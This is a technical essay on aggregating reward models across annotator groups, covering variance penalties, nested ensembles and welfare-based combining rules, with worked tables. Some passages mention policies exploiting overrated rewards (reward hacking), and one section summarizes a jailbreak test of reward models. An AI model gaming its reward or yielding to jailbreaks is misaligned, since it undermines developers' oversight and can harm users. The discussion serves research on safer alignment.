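A difference between annotators doesn't reflect their values if it disappears when they judge again under better conditions. A person's answers can still vary somewhat when they do reflect values. Someone who picks A three times out of four, week after week, has a weak but stable preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

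But a stable difference may still have nothing to do with values. The annotator who thinks the Sieve of Eratosthenes solves the wrong problem will choose the same response if asked again, so subtracting self-disagreement from disagreement between annotators wouldn't remove that difference. The same is true of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect differences in interpretation, and they suggest interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether a question works the same way in different groups.

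A developer can check whether a disagreement comes from a factual mistake by showing annotators the correct information, such as a worked solution or a reliable source, and asking them to choose again. If they switch, they wanted a correct answer but were wrong about which response gave it. If they keep their choice because they care more about clarity than about the error, the disagreement reflects different priorities. This test works well for arithmetic but less well for medicine or politics, where people may dispute the source.

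Without such a check, extra data can make the problem harder to see. If a whole rater pool shares a false belief, more labels from that pool only make its reward model more confident in the mistake. The model will then disagree with the rest of the ensemble as consistently as one trained on raters who have different values.

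## What happens when disagreement between groups lowers the reward?

A disagreement penalty depends only on the total spread of the members' scores. When the members represent different groups of people, that total has two parts. If $r$ is the score from a randomly chosen member and $g$ is that member's group, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid g)\big]}_{\text{within-group}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_g\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid g]\big)}_{\text{between-group}}$$

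The within-group variance is the average spread among members trained for the same group. The between-group variance is the spread of the groups' average scores. The penalty lowers the reward equally for both.

### Same penalty, different causes

Take two equally large groups, each with two ensemble members that learned from that group's choices and differ only in their random seeds. The penalty is half the variance, and the scores are invented:

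| Response | Group 1's members | Group 2's members | Mean | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (divisive) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 (uncertain) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 (bland) | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The bland response has the highest reward after the penalty for disagreement, although the other two have a much higher mean. Training magnifies differences in reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on the mean would give the divisive response about 55 times as often as the bland one. A policy trained with the penalty would give the bland response about 2.7 times as often as the divisive one.

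Only the uncertain response shows model uncertainty. In each group, two models trained on the same people's choices gave it different scores, so at least one of them is wrong. A larger dataset should bring the two scores together and remove the penalty. The response would then beat the bland one if the scores met at 1, and rightly lose to it if they met at 0.

More data wouldn't reduce the 0.5 penalty on the divisive response, because group 1 gives it a 2 and group 2 gives it a 0. The two ensemble members trained on one group could still agree because they share an error, and a penalty on the difference between groups wouldn't correct that error.

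### How group size changes the penalty

If a share $p$ of the members scores a response $d$ points higher than the rest, and the scores don't otherwise vary, the variance is $p(1-p)d^2$. For a gap of two points, the variance is 1 when the groups are equal in size and 0.36 when they split 90 to 10. In the table below, people who like a response give it a 2 and everyone else gives it a 0.

| Share who like the response | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
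|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.36 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.18 in both the top and bottom rows, which is a tenth of the popular response's mean reward but nine tenths of the unpopular one's. A small group that objects to a popular response therefore changes that response's reward only a little, while one that wants something most people don't care for loses nearly all its influence.

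The minimum rule gives every group a veto, regardless of its size. If a group with 1% of the people gives a response a 0, the reward is 0 even if the other 99% love it. When several groups have different tastes, each can block the others' favorites, so a response that nobody strongly likes or dislikes tends to win.

These figures apply when each group's share of the ensemble matches its share of the population. If the developer instead trains one model per group, a group with 10% of the people has half the models, and the variance is 1 instead of 0.36. The number of models trained for each group therefore affects how much that group counts.

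Penalizing disagreement can undo the main benefit of training separate models. In the college-admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained on everyone's choices undervalues information about the Pell Grant because most students don't need it. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth 5 points to them and −0.25 to everyone else. An answer that leaves it out scores 0 for everyone. If separate models learned these values, the mean reward for mentioning the grant would be 0.8, and the policy would mention it. But the between-group variance is 4.41, so a penalty of half the variance lowers the reward to −1.4, and the policy leaves the grant out. Using the minimum reward across the groups, −0.25, leads to the same choice.

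This result depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which comparisons don't determine. The same preferences are consistent with a score of 0 from every group for mentioning the grant, and scores of −5 from low-income students and 0.25 from the rest for leaving it out. Only the scores for leaving it out then differ between groups, so the penalty lowers the reward for leaving it out. If a centering term makes each group's two scores sum to zero, both answers have the same variance and the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them.

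### How the penalty can make every group worse off

A classic argument for using the mean is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, restated in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from people with different preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the mean.

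A penalty on between-group variance violates the condition about indifference. For example, response A might score 2 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, while response B does the reverse. A policy that picks between them by coin flip gives everyone an expected score of 1, which everyone would prefer to a bland response that scores 0.6 for both groups. But A and B each have a penalized reward of 0.5, so the coin flip also gets 0.5, and training favors the bland response.

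The same can happen across prompts without coin flips. If group 1 gets its preferred answer to half of the prompts and group 2 to the other half, both groups average 1. A penalty on each response gives both groups bland answers, which average 0.6. MaxMin-RLHF would choose the distinctive answers because it averages each group's rewards before identifying the worst-off group.

Harsanyi's conditions are open to dispute. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer a guaranteed 0.6 for everyone to a coin flip that leaves half the people with nothing. The theorem also requires utilities that can be compared between people, and reward model scores may not be comparable in that way.

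However, concern for equality can't justify everything the variance penalty does. Suppose a new response scores 4 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. It is better for group 1 than the divisive response and no worse for group 2, yet its penalized reward is 0 instead of 0.5, because the variance has risen from 1 to 4. In general, once a member's score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, raising it further lowers the reward. This can make sense as a precaution against error, since a score far above the others is less credible. But if the scores are accurate, the response gets a lower reward only because group 1 likes it more. The minimum score, by contrast, never falls when one group's score rises.

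*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to behave consistently across contexts. A common method adds a multiple of the variance in loss across contexts to the average loss. Training can then reduce the variance either by improving the model where it does badly or by making it worse where it does well. If one context has reliable, verifiable answers and another has noisy ones, the penalty lowers performance in the reliable context towards that in the noisy one. The paper's remedy blocks the part of the update that lowers performance in the reliable context. A policy trained on several groups' rewards could reduce a disagreement penalty in the same way, by giving worse answers to the group it serves best.

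### One formula for errors and for people

Hahami and colleagues unite the combining rules using an adversary that comes from an argument about error. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the weight of each score $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\beta}$. Substituting this choice gives their formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$.

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself require assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, by assuming that a response's probability of being optimal grows exponentially with its score and averaging over the possible scores. In this version, disagreement raises the reward. They recommend the pessimistic version to guard against error, because a policy will exploit any response that the ensemble overrates.

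Their illustration is an ensemble of ten members scoring a response that they call suspect. Eight give it a high score and two flag it. Suppose that the eight give it a 3 and the two give it a 0, for a mean of 2.4. The table shows how much weight the adversary gives to the two objectors:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the two objectors | Exact reward | Mean − variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2.32 | 2.33 |
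| 1 | 83% | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 0.40 | −0.48 |

If all ten members learned from the same labels, the two low-scoring members may have detected an exploit that the others missed, and giving them extra weight is a sensible precaution. If each member represents a tenth of the population, the same scores may mean that 80% of people like the response and 20% don't. At $\beta = 1$, the dissatisfied 20% then get 83% of the weight. This could be reasonable if the developer doesn't know who will use the system and fears that the annotators are unrepresentative. But it doesn't protect against reward hacking, because no member has overrated the response. The variance formula's −0.48 is harder to defend in either case, since it is lower than any member's score.

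*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) derives the same formula from fairness axioms and uses it to combine the rewards of different people. Its parameter sets how far the rule moves from the utilitarian mean towards the reward of the worst-off person, so a smaller $\beta$ expresses more concern for people who do badly, rather than more distrust of the models. The paper guards against estimation error separately, by looking for the policy that does best under the least favorable of the reward functions that fit each person's choices well enough.

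The formula is therefore the same whether a developer distrusts the models or wants to protect the worst-off, but the right value of $\beta$ may differ. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's KL coefficient as the adversary's $\beta$, though they note that the two have different roles. A developer who did this would change how much disagreement between groups lowers the reward whenever they changed how far training can move the policy. With a coefficient of 1, the divisive response's penalized reward is 0.5. If the developer lowers the coefficient to 0.1 to let training change the policy more, the penalty becomes ten times as large and the reward falls to −4.

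Hahami and colleagues state that the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. A lasting difference between groups fails that condition.

### Methods that treat human disagreement as a fault

Some researchers assume that different annotators are unreliable reporters of one true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) describe crowd-sourced preferences as inevitably "unreliable, inconsistent, or even adversarial". They train simulated robots to walk and handle objects. Their reward models convert each input into a normal distribution over hidden variables, and a strong constraint keeps that distribution close to a standard normal, which keeps the rewards in a narrow range. The ensemble gives more weight to reward models whose distribution is further from the standard normal, which the researchers interpret as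 confidence.

The researchers simulated 100 annotators for each task, who all used the same true reward. The annotators differed in how randomly they chose, how much they favored immediate rewards, how often they made mistakes (up to 20% of the time) and how readily they declared a tie. The new method outperformed PEBBLE, an existing method, when both learned from these annotators. Success was measured by the true reward, so every difference between annotators counted as a defect. That is reasonable when a robot has to stay upright, but the test didn't include annotators who preferred a different way of walking.

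Singha lowers the reward directly when annotators disagree. The method, uncertainty-aware reward discounting, scores an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five learned estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of three annotators' rewards. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is 2 and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. If the five estimates are all 4 and the annotators' standard deviation is 1, the score is 2.

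In the main test, an agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Three trap squares give 4 points each but work against the true objective. Over the last 100 rounds, DQN, a standard algorithm, visited the traps about 4,290 times on average, while Singha's method visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. On a smaller grid, an agent visited the traps about 16 times when its reward was not discounted. Discounting the reward by the annotators' spread alone cut this to 9 visits, by the model's spread alone to 4, and by both to about zero.

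The annotators were simulated and designed to disagree most on traps. Each reported the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for one annotator and 0.3 for another. For the third, it was 0.2 on ordinary squares and 1.0 on traps. The typical spread among the three was therefore about 0.6 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere. If the third annotator had been noisiest at the goal instead, the method would have lowered the reward there. Singha acknowledges that real feedback reflects biases, fatigue and changing preferences, and that the method still needs testing with people.

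The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the same grid size and number of rounds, another table in the paper lists 10 trap visits for Singha's method and 141 for a simpler baseline. The percentage reduction is similar in both tables, but the counts for Singha's method differ by a factor of 27.

Dividing by uncertainty also has the wrong effect on negative values. If an action's average value is −4 and the denominator is 2, its score rises to −2, so disagreement makes a bad action look better. Singha's proofs about the discount assume that the average isn't negative. Reward models often give negative scores, so applying this formula to their output would require a fixed and meaningful zero point.

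Disagreement between people can cause error when the method of combining their views is unreliable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes language models that judge a response on behalf of several groups. The judge's score should be a weighted sum of the groups' satisfaction, but the weights may vary from one judgment to the next. The bland response gets 0.6 whatever the weights are. The divisive response gets 1 with equal weights, 1.2 with 60/40 weights and 0.8 with 40/60 weights. The judge's scores are therefore noisier for divisive responses, even when its estimates of each group's satisfaction are exact. Holding the weights constant removes this error without penalizing divisive responses.

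### When caution is reasonable

The best reason to penalize disagreement between groups is that a response may harm someone. Suppose eight groups out of ten find some advice about cleaning products useful, while the other two warn that following it could injure people. If the objectors have a 20% chance of being right, withholding the advice is better whenever the possible harm is more than four times the benefit. An injury could easily be that harmful, so the developer can be cautious without first settling who is right.

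The objectors may also notice something that the majority overlooks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, and found that majority voting removes minority judgments about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. It hypothesizes that combining people's preferences into one reward may also make models overconfident about contested cases. Its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset, with one family of models. It also acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from one annotator misreading the post.

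Penalizing disagreement gives some influence to annotators who object to an answer as dangerous, but it lowers the reward just as much for equal disagreement that involves no danger. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues read, length divided annotators far more often than safety did. An answer that is too long for some readers needs less caution than one that might injure them. The variance between the groups' scores doesn't estimate how likely the objectors are to be right, and it measures the harm only if the scores do.

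The variance penalty also gives extreme scores a lot of influence. If nine members give a response a 3 and one gives it a 0, the mean minus half the variance is 2.3. If the last member gives it a −10 instead, the result is −5.9. This may be appropriate if −10 stands for a serious injury, but a reward model can also produce such a score by mistake or because of how its training data set the scale.

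*RVPO* (2026) deliberately penalizes variance across objectives. In its medical experiments, the penalty is meant to keep good structure from making up for clinical errors. The designers decided in advance that every objective matters, and the penalty enforces that decision. The paper notes that the method works the same way whatever the objectives mean, and that someone could misuse it by supplying a malicious or biased reward model. It also notes that the penalty grows without limit as disagreement increases. Performance rose and fell irregularly when the researchers varied the penalty's strength, although they did only one training run per setting.

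### A test with jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model is safer when disagreement lowers the reward. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The reward model scored a safe response and a harmful one for each prompt. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the harmful response scored higher.

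The researchers trained ordinary reward models and the two versions of their distributional model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, then compared them. The risk-averse versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus about 2.33 standard deviations. If the harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, its risk-averse score is −0.33. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.30, so it ranks higher.

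| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

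Risk aversion reduced the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. Part of that reduction offset a higher initial rate, since the distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did when responses were ranked by mean reward. The lowest jailbreak rate was 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, but accuracy was two points lower. The researchers tested only which responses the reward models preferred and didn't use the models to train a policy.

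The conflict in this experiment was between two labeling objectives, not between groups of people with different values. The developer wanted responses that met both standards, so lowering the reward of a helpful but harmful answer suited that goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which objective each label reflects could instead train two reward models and combine them explicitly. Their method is meant for developers who lack that information.

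Ranking by a low percentile also doesn't always favor the safer response. It did here because the harmful answers tended to have the wider predicted spread. If people disagreed more about a refusal than about the answer it replaced, as they might over an ordinary medical question, the same rule would penalize the refusal. The accuracy test covered helpfulness across all annotators, so it couldn't show whether risk aversion made the model worse for any particular group.

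### Which penalties are choices about values?

The justification for a penalty depends on the disagreement that it acts on, and so does the evidence that could count against it.

| Source of the disagreement | What a penalty amounts to | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members trained on the same labels | A claim about error | The spread doesn't predict mistakes |
| Groups that disagree about a checkable fact | A claim about error | The response turns out to be correct |
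| Groups that disagree about possible harm | A claim that the objectors may be right, and a choice about how much risk to accept | Evidence about the harm can test the claim, but not the choice |
| Groups that want different things | A choice to favor responses that divide people less | No measurement of error can settle it |

One method can fit more than one row. Banerjee and colleagues treated disagreement as a sign of error when they penalized the spread among ten scoring layers trained on identical labels. In using the same kind of penalty for texts whose aesthetic value divides readers, they were also choosing to hold the policy back on matters of taste. Singha's penalty also treats disagreement as a sign of error, which is correct for the simulated annotators, but with real groups the penalty could become a choice about whose preferences the system should serve.

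## How can model error be penalized without penalizing value differences?

An ensemble with one member per group can't separate model error from value differences. If the member for group 1 scores a response 2 and the member for group 2 scores it 0, the gap may come from what the groups want or from the randomness of training. With several members trained for each group, the spread of their scores roughly measures how unreliable that group's score is. A developer can penalize that spread and then decide separately how to combine the scores of groups that want different things.

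This nested design is an untested proposal. Coste and colleagues varied the random seed, Gleave and Irving resampled the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues changed the pretrained model, but none of them did so within separate annotator groups.

### Several members for each group

The reward models trained on one annotator group should differ in as many sources of error as is practical. Varying the random seed shows how much chance in training affects the scores. Training on different samples of the group's annotators shows how much the scores depend on who happened to take part.

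Sampling people rather than comparisons matters. If ten people made 1,000 comparisons each, a random half of the comparisons would still come from the same ten people. The ensemble members could then agree closely even if another ten people from the group would have chosen differently.

Varying the base model shows how much the reward scores depend on pretraining, though it costs the most. The reward models for every group should be trained from the same set of base models, because otherwise a difference between base models would look like a difference between groups.

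Let $r_{gj}$ be the score from member $j$ of group $g$, and let each group have $m$ members. The group's mean and variance are

$$\bar r_g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j r_{gj}, \qquad s_g^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_j (r_{gj} - \bar r_g)^2$$

Dividing by $m-1$ corrects for the fact that the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The reward is then

$$R = F(\tilde r_1, \dots, \tilde r_G), \qquad \tilde r_g = \bar r_g - \lambda s_g^2$$

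where $G$ is the number of groups and $F$ is a rule for combining them that the developer states in advance. To keep arbitrary constants out of the spread, each score should be the response's lead over a fixed reference response to the same prompt, such as the starting model's answer.

Suppose three equally weighted groups each have four members and a within-group variance of 0.4, and their means are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their penalized scores are 1.6, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.8. An ordinary penalty on the variance of all twelve scores would give a score of 0.60. Nearly 60% of that penalty comes from differences between the groups' means, which the nested penalty does not penalize.

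### Estimating how far apart the groups are

The nested penalty doesn't use the variance between groups, but a developer still needs to know whether the groups differ enough to justify separate reward models. In the example, the variance of the three means is $(0.8^2 + 0^2 + 0.8^2)/2 = 0.64$. Part of this is error, because each mean averages only four noisy scores. If the members' errors are independent, error adds the within-group variance divided by $m$, so the standard estimator from the analysis of variance subtracts that amount:

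$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g (\bar r_g - \bar r)^2 - \frac{\overline{s^2}}{m} = 0.64 - \frac{0.4}{4} = 0.54$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group means and $\overline{s^2}$ is the average within-group variance. If the means were 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 instead, their variance would be 0.01 and the estimate would be −0.09. A negative estimate means the groups differ no more than expected from error alone.

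The estimate is very rough for a single response. Even if these three groups are the only ones that matter, the 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.35, assuming normally distributed errors. A developer can get a more useful figure by averaging over hundreds of responses on one topic. That average should include negative values, because replacing them with zeros would overstate the differences between the groups.

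### What the estimate misses

The subtraction is too small when a group's members learn from overlapping samples of the same recruits. Suppose that 0.1 of the within-group variance comes from random seeds and 0.3 from resampling the annotators. Averaging four members reduces this variance from 0.4 to 0.1, but every member still depends on the people the developer originally recruited, which adds 0.3 to the error variance of the group's mean. Subtracting the full 0.4 instead of 0.1 lowers the estimated variance between groups from 0.54 to 0.24, so more than half of the apparent value difference came from which annotators happened to be recruited. The original subtraction would be right if each member had a separate set of annotators, but each would then learn from only a quarter of the group's data.

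Small groups have the largest sampling error. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that each further division of a population leaves fewer observations in every subgroup. They recommend reporting the size of each subgroup and comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions. They also suggest including questions that the groups answer alike, since any group differences a model predicts on those questions are spurious.

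The nested penalty also misses errors that all of a group's models share, such as overrating padded answers. If the other groups' models don't make the same error, it raises the estimated variance between groups and looks like a preference for padded answers.

The spread can also be too small on responses unlike the training data, because members built on the same base model may extrapolate in similar ways. Groups may also appear to differ on such responses only because their annotators compared different kinds of responses. If group 1 judged medical answers and group 2 judged recipes, their models may disagree about legal advice for reasons unrelated to either group's views on it. Having every group judge the same comparisons would remove this difference in coverage.

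### Checking with random groups and repeated judgments

A developer can check whether group labels carry information by replacing them with random ones. The developer shuffles the annotators into groups of the same sizes, with about the same number of comparisons, then retrains the reward models and recomputes the average variance between groups. If the labels carry no information, the real groups have a one in 20 chance of producing a larger value than all of 19 random shuffles. For three groups of four members, 19 shuffles require 228 extra reward models, so a developer would probably train only small output layers on a frozen language model.

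Groups formed by clustering annotators' choices need a stricter test, because they will nearly always differ more than random groups on the choices used to form them. The developer can form the clusters from half of each annotator's choices, then check whether they differ more than random groups on the other half.

Real groups can also differ more than random ones because one pool worked under worse conditions or misunderstood the task. To detect some of these problems, the developer can have annotators from each group judge some of the most contested pairs again on another day, after a rest, with the two responses in the opposite order. Only the new answers should count, because the developer chose the pairs for their large gaps, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink when measured again. With 50 people per group, a gap between 70% and 40% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points,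 which is small enough to confirm a large difference but not one of 10 points.

If a group is split 50/50 but its annotators mostly make the same choices when asked again, the group may need dividing. If they often reverse their choices, the group's reward model gives both responses nearly equal scores, which can look like a value difference when compared with the scores from the model of a group with firm views.

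Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording some items as well as repeating them, because rewording detects judgments that depend on how a question is phrased. In their own small survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore probably can't avoid repeating items by screening out certain kinds of people, although this analysis used the indirect measure of inconsistency, which also counts careful distinctions between prompts.

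Applying either check to a nested ensemble is also a proposal. Neither check would reveal that a group consistently misreads the question or that its members share a false belief.

### A robotics method with three networks per cluster

The existing method closest to the nested design is PREC, from *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. It clusters users by their preferences and trains three small reward networks for each cluster on top of one frozen encoder. The encoder learns beforehand to predict how a robot's movements change its position and speed. This training uses no human judgments, so label noise can't affect the encoder.

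The three networks are meant to make the reward less variable when labels are scarce. The policy's reward is the average of their outputs, so the spread among them doesn't affect it. PREC therefore averages out some error within each cluster but doesn't penalize what remains. All the networks also share the encoder and any errors it introduces.

The paper tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy use, posture and a regular gait, and labelled 50 or 100 short clips of movement as good or bad. In some runs, simulated mistakes changed 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC trained one policy per cluster.

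With three or five clusters and no label noise, PREC did better on every robot than both a single reward model for everyone and a separate model for each user. It scored higher on users' average satisfaction, the average for the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is uneven. Its advantage mostly persisted with noisy labels.

This supports grouping people when each supplies few labels, but the main comparison of PREC's components kept all three networks, so the networks' contribution is unknown. The comparison tested the encoder's pretraining and the leak, a rule that gives users in other clusters 5% of the normal weight in training. For a cluster of three users out of 30, the other 27 supply about 31% of the training weight. Removing the leak lowered the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% from 0.48 to 0.36 on one robot but only from 0.57 to 0.56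 on another.

The same simulation could test the nested penalty with little extra work, since the networks already exist. A researcher could subtract each cluster's spread from its reward and, because the users' true preferences are known, measure whether the users end up better or worse off.

### Four ways to combine the groups

Penalizing error within each group still leaves the choice of the rule $F$. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a family of rules from welfare economics. With a weight $w_g$ for each group, the family is

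$$W_\alpha = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, u_g^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $u_g$ is the group's satisfaction, the weights add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality matters. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the weighted mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off group.

The table applies three of these rules to invented scores for three responses to one prompt. The scores already include the penalty for error.

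| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Weighted mean | Geometric mean | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 | **6.7** | 5.66 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | **5.76** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | **5** |

Each rule selects a different response. Separate policies would give A to group 1, B to group 2 and C to group 3, for a weighted mean of 7.7 and a worst-off score of 5. By these measures, separate policies do at least as well as any shared response because nobody has to accept a compromise.

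Training a separate policy for each group has other drawbacks. The system has to learn which group a user belongs to, let the user choose, or pick a policy at random, as pairwise calibration allows. Each policy also trains against only one group's reward models, so other groups' models can't lower the reward for an exploit. And someone has to check every policy before release. The PREC paper gives the example of medical exoskeletons, for which American regulators require software validation and risk analysis, and keeps the number of policies small for that reason.

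Unlike the weighted mean, the geometric mean and the worst-off rule depend on the arbitrary constants in the groups' scores. For example, adding ten points to every score in the table makes A the winner by geometric mean. The geometric mean also can't handle negative scores.

Taking equality into account also requires more data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same mean, but the first has a higher geometric mean. The survey reports that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to choose by geometric mean, because it can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions, provided the dataset records which two came from the same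 person.

The survey also describes maximal lotteries, a rule that needs no scores. It picks a response at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat by majority vote on average. This avoids comparing satisfaction between groups, but a minority may never get the response it prefers. In the table, 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so the lottery always selects A.

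The error penalty can also make the worst-off rule select a group because its reward models are unreliable. Suppose two groups both have a mean score of 5, but the within-group variance is 0.4 for the first and 4 for the second, which has few annotators. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their penalized scores are 4.8 and 3, so the policy trains for the second group even though both may be equally well served. One remedy would be to identify the worst-off group from the unpenalized means and use the penalty only in that group's reward.

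Another is partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small groups towards those for everyone. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if the developer states the assumptions behind it. PREC's leak is a form of partial pooling, and the 31% share for outsiders shows how much influence a small group can lose.

### Testing the rules on statements for a group

Bakker and colleagues tested their rules with people in the United Kingdom. Participants in groups of four or five wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then generated 16 statements from these opinions that the group might agree on.

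A reward model then predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement. It received the question, the participant's written opinion and the statement, so it could predict a new person's views without an annotator number or a demographic label. In the main version, the system showed the group the statement with the highest average predicted agreement.

On questions that divided the group, this system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same language model without the selection step. Participants also preferred their favorite of the system's statements to their favorite opinion from another member 65% of the time, although those opinions weren't written to win agreement.

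The statements reflected the particular people in the group. When the system left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statement less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality almost as highly.

Changing how statements were selected made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared selection by the mean, the product and the minimum of the predicted scores, and only one comparison gave a clear result. The least satisfied participant agreed more with statements selected by the mean than with those selected by the minimum, even though the minimum rule is meant to favor that participant.

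Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean already favored statements that raised the lowest ratings, so the rules had similar effects. Errors in the reward model are another possible reason. The minimum depends on one participant's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can decide the outcome, while the mean averages it with everyone else's scores. The reward model was also trained on each person's comparisons between statements, which leave that person's zero point undetermined. Bakker and colleagues assume that scores are comparable between people, and this assumption matters much more for the minimum and the product than for the mean.

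The study therefore shows that a system can predict individuals' reactions and combine them by a stated rule, but it gives no evidence that the choice of rule matters in practice. The choice may matter when the candidates differ more than they did here, where all 16 were attempts at consensus by one model. The study also used a single reward model, so there was no spread between models to penalize. To protect against noise, the researchers instead had participants rate every statement twice in a session of up to an hour, and excluded people with inconsistent ratings from the reward model's training.

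### The worst-off group on average or for every response

The worst-off rule can apply to each response or to a group's average over many responses, and the two versions can lead to different policies. Suppose the example also has a second prompt with two possible responses, D and E. The three groups value D at 6, 9 and 12, and they all value E at 7. Scoring each response by its minimum across groups selects C for the first prompt and E for the second.

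| Policy | Group 1's average | Group 2's average | Group 3's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and E (highest minimum for each prompt) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and D | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Every group has a higher average with A and D, even though both responses have a lower minimum than the alternatives. MaxMin-RLHF would prefer A and D, since it compares the groups' average rewards. In general, averaging the minimum can never give more than taking the minimum of the averages:

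$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g r_g\big] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[r_g\big]$$

The two sides are equal only if the same group is worst off every time, or ties for worst off.

Averaging makes sense if people in every group ask both kinds of question. But someone in group 3 who asks only the first kind gets a response worth 1 instead of 5. A good answer to one prompt also doesn't make up for a response to another that could injure somebody, so a developer might use the minimum for safety and averages for style.

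### Choosing the people and their weights

All of these rules take the groups and their weights as given. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the result of equal weighting depends on how the groups are divided. If the three groups in the first table had equal weights, B would have the highest mean, at 5.33. If the developer then split group 1 into two groups with identical preferences, A would win with 5.75, although nobody's opinion had changed. Weights in proportion to population avoid this problem, but the developer still has to decide which population to represent.

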